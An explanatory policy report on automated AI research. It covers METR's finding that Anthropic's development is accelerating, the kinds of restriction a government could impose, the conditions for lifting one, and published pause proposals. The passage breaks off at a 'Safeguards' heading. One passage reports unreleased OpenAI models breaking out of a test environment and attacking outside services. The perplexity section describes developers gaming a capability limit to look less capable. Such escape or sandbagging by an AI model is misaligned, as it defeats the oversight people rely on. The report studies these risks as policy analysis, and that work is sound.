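# How Government Restrictions on Automated AI Research Would Be Lifted

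## What is being restricted, and the ways a restriction can end

Automated AI research is research and engineering to improve AI systems, carried out largely by AI systems themselves. The companies that build frontier models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached, are giving a growing share of this work to their existing models. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of these companies signed an open letter asking for government support for tools to "deliberately pace" such research, according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US policy institute. A government that went further and restricted automated AI research would need one rule for starting the restriction and another for ending it. The rule for ending it determines how long people live with the restriction's drawbacks and how much danger remains when it is lifted.

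### How AI systems do AI research

Building a frontier model takes engineering (writing the code and running the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and how to interpret the results). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

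The evidence on research is narrower. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another trial, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible performance. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

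Humans still choose what to work on. To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had led a session down a wrong path and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the human's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong, the figures measure improvement between models and are not evidence that Claude has better judgement than the people it works for.

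If AI systems also took over the choosing, they could design and build their own successors without human help, and each successor could do the same. This is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic said in June that it had not reached this point and that doing so was not inevitable.

### What an acceleration warning would rest on

An acceleration warning would be an official finding that AI is speeding up its own development enough to call for a government response. No government has publicly issued one. The nearest thing is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR accepts no payment from the companies for this testing, but they give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's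 *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. For the assessment, METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main supporting finding, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Since October 2025, that number has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was even less certain about the overall pace of improvement and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

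A faster pace does not by itself show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* traced an earlier speedup, visible in three of four metrics, to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. It also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working at up to twelve times their normal speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speedup is not the same as the company's.

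The "about twice" estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The index covers tasks with checkable answers and may overstate progress on messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, making the recent pace look faster by comparison. Outsiders cannot resolve these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He said the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster. These concerns are legitimate, and would apply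 equally to a government agency that had to justify a restriction, or its removal, in public.

In September 2026, Anthropic also published its own index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, as rated by Anthropic's own models. Thezvi relays an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. The index does not measure how fast the models improve, however. If computing power for experiments limited progress, Claude's share could rise steeply while the pace of improvement stayed the same.

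Until METR's report came out, Anthropic said publicly that AI had less than doubled the pace of its research. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that private version. Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 in a later card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than these because METR counted models that Anthropic had not released.

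METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic and METR therefore reached different conclusions from largely the same data about a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. If a legislature had written "a doubling of pace" into law, both the start and the end of a restriction would have depended on who did the calculation and whether unreleased models counted.

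### What a government could restrict

The possible restrictions run from light to heavy:

- Reporting duties, under which developers tell a regulator how fast their models are improving and how much of the work AI does.
- Compulsory testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for this in June 2026, with automated research among the risks to test for, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports.
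- Waiting periods, during which a developer may not use a newly trained model to improve future ones.
- Compute limits, which cap the computing power that a developer may devote to AI-run experiments or to a single training run.
- A halt on training new frontier models at all.

How a restriction is worded matters as much as how strict it is. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone. A restriction that covered only fully autonomous research would therefore leave most of today's acceleration untouched, while one that covered every use of AI assistance would affect almost every engineer in the company. Lorica lists the definition of AI-driven self-improvement as an open question for regulators. The definition matters both when a restriction is imposed and when it is lifted, because officials cannot certify that an activity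 has become safe without first defining it.

As of December 2026, no government has publicly put a waiting period, a compute limit or a training halt on automated AI research into force. Reporting duties are in force under the European Union's AI Act and California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which require developers of the most capable models to assess and report serious risks, but neither law limits how much of the research AI may do. The Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, but the order covered who could use the models, not whether the models could work on their successors. The only waiting period now on offer is Anthropic's voluntary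 14 days, shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

### A pause toward what?

Jungpil Hahn, a professor of information systems at the National University of Singapore, objected to Anthropic's June post the same month. In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, he asked what a pause would be for, and what alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, would have to achieve before development resumed. He also asked how well people would need to understand what happens inside the models, which institutions would have to exist, and who would verify them. He wrote that a pause without such criteria is "merely a deferral".

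Hahn overstates what Anthropic asked for. The company wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier work, as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, but it did not call for a pause. eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* notes that Anthropic also said a useful slowdown would need clear rules for what triggers or ends a pause. Hahn acknowledges this but objects that the company didn't supply those rules, and he is right. A restriction with no rule for ending it will last until somebody loses patience, or stay because nobody is responsible for removing it, whether or not the danger has passed.

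There are broadly five ways to supply the missing rule.

A restriction can end on a set date. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for a halt of this kind, lasting six months. Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, and the restriction lapses if officials do nothing. But the date arrives whether or not the risk has fallen.

A restriction can end when a measurement reaches an agreed level. The law might lift it once the pace of improvement had fallen back below some multiple of its earlier rate, or once developers' monitoring caught a stated share of misbehaving agents in tests. This links the end of the restriction to the danger only as closely as the measurement tracks that danger, and an estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method is a weak link.

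An authority, such as a minister, an agency or a legislature, can decide whether to end a restriction. It can weigh any available evidence, including evidence that the restriction's drafters did not foresee. The restriction stays in force if the authority does nothing, and the outcome depends on the authority's judgement and independence.

A restriction can end when the restricted company proves that its work is safe, though the release may apply only to that company. The burden of proof is on the company, which has the best data and the strongest reason to produce it, so the restriction stays if doubt remains. Hahn's question about how much understanding would be enough then becomes a question about the standard of proof.

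An outside event can also remove the reason for the restriction. Progress might stall for lack of chips, electricity or new ideas, a possibility that Anthropic describes but considers unlikely. Or a rival country might refuse to stop, so that the restriction no longer provided much safety. Anthropic concedes in its own post that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". If the restriction ended because of a rival, the danger would be as great as before, and possibly greater.

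In practice, people combine these ways of ending a restriction. Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and Amodei says it will wait longer if its safety and security work is not satisfactory by then. This delay combines an end date with a decision by an authority, in this case the same company that the delay restrains.

### Lifting too early and lifting too late

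A government that lifts a restriction too early exposes people to the harm it meant to prevent. Fist and Khan describe what that harm might be. AI could learn to help design dangerous viruses before anyone had built defences. Models could also improve faster than their developers' ability to control them. That control is already imperfect. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside services. A single company's internal models could also get so far ahead of public ones that the company gained unusual power over everyone else. Most of the people harmed would work outside the industry, and many live in countries with no say in the decision. Hahn makes this last point about his own region, which builds no frontier models.

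Lifting a restriction too late deprives people of the benefits of faster progress, which Fist and Khan say include new cures and abundant robotic labour. The delay harms patients, usually without their ever learning which treatment came late. It also harms companies that obeyed the restriction if others did not. Safety research can be held back too. The Claude agents that outdid two human researchers were working on a safety problem, and a broadly worded restriction would have stopped them.

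Let *p* be the probability that automated AI research is still too dangerous to release, *H* the harm from releasing it in that case, and *D* the benefit lost by keeping the restriction for a further period when the research is safe. Lifting the restriction is the better choice when *pH* < (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when *p* < *D*/(*D* + *H*). If *H* and *D* are equal, a government should lift the restriction as soon as the research is more likely safe than not. If *H* is 99 times *D*, it should wait until *p* falls below 1%.

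Much of the dispute over pacing AI is about these quantities. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for an AI system that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. He fears that humanity could lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, as thezvi records in a later post. With *H* that large, almost no harm from delay would justify an early release. Fist and Khan put more weight on the chance that shortages of computing power or data, or diminishing returns to research effort, will hold progress to its current rate, and they favour preparations that would cost little if the risks proved overblown. Nobody has measured *p* or *H*, and METR's best estimate of how fast one company is moving, which is a much easier question, ranges from 1.3 to 3.

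## Why an AI acceleration warning does not end by itself

Waiting makes automated AI research safer to release only if *p*, the probability that it is still too dangerous, falls in the meantime. During a pandemic or a financial panic, the danger tends to fall on its own, as infected people recover with some immunity or frightened lenders start lending again. The danger behind an acceleration warning would come from trained models, research methods and chips, which would all still exist after the research stopped.

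### How two emergencies ended

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020 and ended the emergency on 5 May 2023. WHO (2023) cited falling deaths, fewer hospital and intensive care admissions, and high immunity from infection, vaccination or both. A committee of experts had to judge, without numerical thresholds, whether COVID-19 was still an extraordinary event, whether it threatened other countries by spreading, and whether it might need a coordinated international response. The committee concluded that the virus would continue to circulate and evolve but was no longer unusual or unexpected.

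When the COVID-19 emergency ended, WHO's director-general said the disease had killed someone every three minutes in the previous week, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The virus was still there, but the emergency ended because far fewer of the people who caught it died.

The US Federal Reserve's emergency lending of 2008 ended more cleanly. That autumn, investors became reluctant to buy commercial paper, the short-term debt that many businesses rely on. The Fed lent to a special company that bought three-month commercial paper directly from businesses, as the Federal Reserve's *Commercial Paper Funding Facility (CPFF)* explains. The facility's holdings peaked at $350 billion in January 2009, according to the Yale New Bagehot Project's *Market Support Programs*. They had fallen to $8.6 billion by the week before the facility closed on 1 February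 2010, according to Financial Planning's *Fed Liquidity Programs Hurt, Worked* (2010).

The Fed had priced the facility so that businesses would leave it. A business selling unsecured paper paid two percentage points above a benchmark for expected overnight interest rates, or one point if it supplied collateral or a guarantee. Once ordinary investors would lend for less, a business had no reason to borrow from the Fed again. The Federal Reserve's *Monthly Report on Credit and Liquidity Programs and the Balance Sheet* (2010) says the facility closed because markets were working better, and borrowers repaid every loan in full.

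Businesses could choose whether to use the Fed's facility, so falling use was evidence that the panic had passed. AI companies could not opt out of a restriction on research, and a regulator could not judge the danger by how much they wanted the restriction lifted.

### How the hazard can grow under a restriction

When a government halts automated AI research, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the methods researchers already know, and the data centres all remain. Depending on what the law covers, the methods and the stock of chips can also keep improving.

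A government might cap the computing power that a developer may use for one training run. The capability a run can reach depends on its *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. If this efficiency grows by a factor of *a* each year, a run at the cap has *a*ᵗ times its original effective compute after *t* years. After two years, that is 9 times if efficiency grows threefold each year, and 36 times if it grows sixfold.

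Nobody knows the true rate. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates from 1.5 to 10. They also estimate that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), which makes it possible to translate each rate into capability:

| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year | Effective compute after two years under a fixed cap | Approximate gain on the index |
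|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models (2025) | 1.5× | 2.3× | 5 points |
| Initial training, frontier models (2025) | 2.5× | 6.3× | 12 points |
| Initial training (2024) | 3× | 9× | 14 points |
| All stages of training (2025) | 3.5× | 12× | 16 points |
| Illustration only, no published estimate | 6× | 36× | 23 points |
| All stages of training (2026) | 10× | 100× | 30 points |

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Developers could therefore make roughly that much progress in two years while obeying a fixed cap. To hold effective compute constant, the government would have to cut the cap each year to a third of its previous level if methods improved threefold a year, or to a tenth if they improved tenfold.

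There are two reasons to think that progress under a cap would be slower than this. The estimates come from years in which the leading companies were rapidly adding staff and computing power. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, algorithms improve at a steady rate only while research effort keeps growing, so a restriction that froze staff and experiments would slow the algorithms too. Also, some improvements pay off only in large training runs. The paper illustrates this with an extreme case in which capability *C* depends on algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *T* as follows:

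*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

With *T* fixed, better algorithms stop helping once *A* exceeds *T*, and capability stays at *T*². But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were able to do large runs. Under a long-lasting cap, they might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

The ninefold figure is probably too high for a restriction that also limits experiments and AI assistance. It could be too low for one that caps only the largest training runs and leaves companies free to automate everything else.

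### How a restriction removes the evidence for lifting it

If the law lets a restriction end once the pace of improvement has fallen back to its earlier rate, a halt on training would soon meet that condition, because companies that train no new models record no improvement. The regulator could not tell from the pace alone whether the danger had passed or the halt was merely working. If the regulator then lifted the halt, the acceleration could resume.

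METR's November 2026 finding of an acceleration depended heavily on new models. As thezvi points out, one could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a sustained acceleration became clear only with the unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these finished training between July and October. A halt on training from June would have prevented all three, leaving METR with much weaker grounds for saying that anything had accelerated.

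METR had a similar difficulty in an experiment on how much AI tools speed up software developers. In February, METR (2026) reported that its data had become unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part, as they did not want to work without AI. This left METR short of people working without AI to compare with those using it. A regulator enforcing a strict restriction would lack the other half of the comparison, people working with AI.

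Pandemic restrictions raise the same problem, since keeping people apart lowers infections whether or not the virus has become less dangerous. WHO's director-general also worried in May 2023 that countries were reporting much less surveillance data. But WHO had evidence about immunity, which helps predict what will happen once people mix freely again. An AI regulator would likewise need evidence that helps predict what will happen once the restrictions are lifted.

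A regulator could license small, supervised trials during the restriction to estimate what would happen if it ended. Cunningham and colleagues suggest similar trials to learn how well labour and computing power can replace each other in AI research. Companies would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, possibly with AI labour in place of human labour, and measure how much progress each team makes. Such trials are expensive, however, and a result from a small team may not hold for a company with a hundred thousand chips.

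### The overhang argument

Opponents of pauses often argue that a restriction builds up an *overhang* of stored progress, then releases it all at once. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or almost elevenfold in two years. Suppose a government caps the compute used in each training run for two years, methods improve threefold a year, and a developer's chips grow as fast as the world's. Just before the cap ends, the developer's largest legal run has 9 times the original effective compute. Just after, it can have 98 times. This elevenfold difference corresponds to about 16 points on the Epoch index, again roughly the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, and the gain could arrive in a single training run.

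In the extreme case where better algorithms need more compute to be useful, the cap keeps capability flat for two years. The jump afterward is even larger, at 98-fold, because the improved methods and the additional chips take effect together. A cap that succeeds in holding capability down may therefore be more dangerous to remove.

The argument depends on companies continuing to buy chips at the old rate even though they cannot use them for larger training runs, which they might not do. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors finance most of the leading companies' spending, and that even minor obstacles to deploying models would slow revenue and further growth in computing power. If a restriction made investors doubt future profits, companies would have accumulated fewer chips by the time it was lifted.

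A restriction that covered experiments would leave fewer new methods available once it was lifted, as well as smaller models. Researchers have little incentive to look for methods that need forbidden amounts of compute, and they cannot confirm that such methods work. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

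Without any restriction, the developer in the example would still have reached 98 times the original effective compute on the same date, but would have passed through the intermediate levels instead of jumping past them. The restriction therefore delays the dangerous capability without adding to it. But society loses the chance to adapt to each intermediate level, which could matter a great deal if safeguards tend to improve in response to failures. The government could restore some of that chance by raising the cap gradually.

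The overhang is a good reason not to lift a cap in one step. It is a weaker argument against imposing a cap at all, because that would require the lost practice with intermediate models to outweigh two years of preparation. The concern is greatest under a law that limits only final training runs, and least under one that also limits experiments and chip purchases.

### What can improve in the meantime

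During the COVID-19 pandemic, immunity grew while the virus remained. The AI equivalents of immunity are safeguards inside companies, monitoring of what models do, checks that other developers are obeying the rules, and defences in the rest of society. All of these can improve during a restriction while the models stay the same.

Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Fist and Khan's essay, says a slowdown could allow time for improvements such as tighter security around biology laboratories and better alignment. Fist and Khan mention protective equipment and safeguards that stop AI from helping with biological attacks. thezvi reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wants a pause to last until alignment and security are in a much better place. A fall in the pace of AI progress would not meet Christiano's condition, which depends on the state of the precautions.

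Precautions against AI acceleration do not spread from person to person as immunity can. Somebody has to pay for the equipment, train the inspectors and do the alignment research. Two years of restriction would lower the danger only if governments used the time for this work, including defences against viruses nobody has yet seen. If they did nothing, the danger could be greater at the end than at the start, because algorithms and chips would have improved.

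Some precautions also need access to the restricted technology. Researchers need a highly capable model to test whether a monitoring system can catch one. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued in November that more access gives reviewers a clearer picture, according to ETV Bharat. A restriction that made companies withhold their best models from outside reviewers would slow the work that could justify lifting it.

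### When a warning could end naturally

A warning could be false. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written after an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores, the writer Benjamin Todd considered explanations other than AI speeding up research. Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch index and might have caught up, or it might have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Todd noted that Claude Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor, so it may have been about five times as large. A company cannot repeat such a leap every few months, so the pace would soon have dropped back if extra compute had caused the jump. METR has since ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but a future warning at another company could still be caused by it.

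A real acceleration could also run out. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three quantities:

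- The return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. The economists set this to 1, since they take both to have roughly tripled each year.
- The proportional increase in research effort, *r*, from one extra point on the Epoch index.
- The 6.5 points that the index gains when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *e*.

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement speeds up the next, but below 1 the rate of improvement falls unless companies add people or compute. The dividing line is 1 × *r* × 6.5 = 1, or *r* ≈ 0.15, so one extra index point has to make research about 15% more productive to reach it.

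There is almost no direct evidence on *r*. As a rough check, the economists use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives about 9% per point, so the loop has roughly 60% of the strength it would need. The survey answers are probably too high, which would make the true figure lower.

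By these numbers, the acceleration would fade if a restriction froze staff and computing power. But 9% is an average since February 2025, and the economists think the figure has been rising. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

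The evidence on bottlenecks is mixed too. In a trial that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers produced gains for longer. METR later found no sign of a bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress over the following 12 months. However, METR changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has no confidence in this conclusion, according to Infobae.

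Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of training than with others, which could produce a temporary "growth spurt". Code that already uses chips at 50% efficiency, for instance, can at most become twice as efficient. Once AI had made the easy improvements, progress would slow until AI learned to make the harder ones, and a warning about pace would end on its own. But the models built during the spurt would remain just as capable of designing a virus or breaking into a computer network. A government that had imposed its restriction because of those capabilities would still have its original reason to keep it.

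### A health emergency that has not ended

Polio is the closest medical parallel to such a lasting hazard. WHO declared the international spread of poliovirus an emergency on 5 May 2014 and asked its expert committee to reassess it every three months, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. At its 45th meeting, in May 2026, the committee unanimously decided that the emergency should continue. Wild poliovirus was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan, as The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic* reports.

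This emergency has lasted a long time despite frequent review. The virus can spread from the two remaining countries to any place where too few people are vaccinated, so the reason for the emergency remains despite success in most of the world. AI models and methods can also cross borders, and much faster.

WHO applies the same international health rules to polio and COVID-19, but with different goals. It wants to eradicate polio, and its *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reviews progress against a target of stopping the remaining wild transmission in 2026. With COVID-19, it accepted that the virus would stay. WHO's *Review Committee regarding Standing Recommendations for COVID-19* (2023) records that WHO left temporary recommendations in force for three more months and convened a committee to advise on standing ones.

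A government could not eradicate the methods behind automated AI research, because it cannot make researchers forget them. If it waited for the danger to disappear before lifting a restriction, the restriction could last longer than the polio emergency. To end the restriction the way WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency, the government would have to decide how much protection is enough to live with the danger, and have permanent rules ready to take over.

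## Exit conditions in published proposals

Seven published proposals for halting or limiting advanced AI go some way towards defining how much protection is enough. Most of them target either the training of new frontier models or *superintelligence*, AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They would restrict automated AI research mainly by forbidding what it produces. Their terms for ending a restriction depend on four things:

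- Capability: what AI systems can do.
- Safeguards: how well people can monitor and control those systems.
- Institutions: whether governments have the agreements, inspectors and laws to enforce safe conduct.
- Consent: whether the public or its representatives agree to go on.

### The terms for ending

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports. They want a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for going ahead. A government could keep the ban after both conditions were met without contradicting the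 statement. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether they had been met.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, published a draft international agreement the following month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes to halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. The risks it lists are human extinction from misaligned AI, geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors. Solving alignment would therefore not be enough to end the halt, since hostile states and terrorists could misuse a perfectly obedient system. MIRI sets this high bar because it thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026).

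*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a story about how governments could slow AI development, presented as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Countries agree in 2029 to share research data so that all of them can enforce safety rules. They hold AI at the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035, then pause until 2040 to improve alignment and safety protocols. They then lift the pause and let developers scale up to superintelligence. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so". The story's writers could choose to have the safety work succeed by 2040, but a legislature that copied the date into law would have no assurance that the work would be finished by then.

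In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of its authors, told Nautilus that frontier training would stop for maybe ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training. Holliday and two co-authors wrote in Mint that the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. These are estimates of how long a pause could hold, and they give little indication of how long the safety work would take.

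In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers impose limits on themselves (Pachocki, 2026). He recommends measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Developers would commit to not crossing a perplexity limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*). He eventually wants a series of such limits, but he has not set a first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

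In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, with the first test focusing on whether people can monitor the models. They also want a limit on how far AI may surpass people. This limit could rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and human capabilities grow. They write that "society must answer" how far AI should ultimately exceed human intelligence, but do not say how society would do so.

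Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligent AI through an act of Congress. A federal ban stays in force until Congress repeals or amends it, unless the act provides another way to end it. Congress can repeal a ban without finding that the danger has passed.

| Proposal | What must be true | Who judges | If nobody decides | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
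| Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | Scientists and the public, through no named body | The ban stays | Safeguards, consent |
| MIRI draft agreement | Development can proceed without risk of extinction, instability or misuse | The states that join | The halt stays | Safeguards, institutions |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Alignment and safety work has succeeded, which happens by 2040 in the story | The governments in the agreement, led by the US and China | The story has them decide | Capability, safeguards, institutions |
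| Hardwired pause | About ten years have passed, or the pause can no longer hold | The US and China | Training stays impractical while chips that can do it are scarce | Institutions |
| Pachocki's limits | Monitoring has reached a concrete milestone | Developers, under a shared standard | Developers who made the commitment stay below the limit | Capability, safeguards |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Developers have demonstrated safeguards, and confidence and human capabilities have grown | "Society", through no named body | Developers stay below the threshold | Capability, safeguards, consent |
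| Sanders and Casar's ban | Congress has voted to end it, unless the act provides otherwise | Congress | The ban stays | Consent |

### Capability

In these proposals, capability mostly determines where development must stop, and the other conditions determine when it may continue. A stopping point is useful only if outsiders can tell when a company has reached it. Plan A's stopping point, the level of top human experts, would be hard to define because a model can surpass experts at mathematics while still being worse at managing a long project.

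Perplexity at least gives a number. A model divides text into short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of *N* tokens, log-perplexity is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ)

where *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.76 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among *e*^0.76, or roughly 2.1, equally likely tokens.

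OpenAI computes its scores on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70.

Developers could reach that range soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit a line with one bend to OpenAI's published scores. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. If developers set their first limit at 0.70, they would have little time to agree on the conditions for crossing it.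 The new rate may not be reliable. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend is a measurement artefact. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing models from one company. If a developer's tokenizer divides text into longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the score rises even if the model is equally good. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test data and tokenizer, and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte, which divides the model's total prediction error by the length of the original text. They would also need test data that no company had trained on.

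A company under a perplexity limit would want its models to look less capable than they were. It could choose longer tokens, or leave out training data that resembled the test. It could also keep improving its models in ways perplexity does not capture. Thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning adds capability without lowering perplexity, and would combine perplexity with other measurements.

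Any developer can also undermine a shared limit by keeping its scores private. Thezvi wants Anthropic to publish its scores, but thinks securities law may make this difficult until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends. Developers cannot force one another to disclose their scores, but a government could.

### Safeguards

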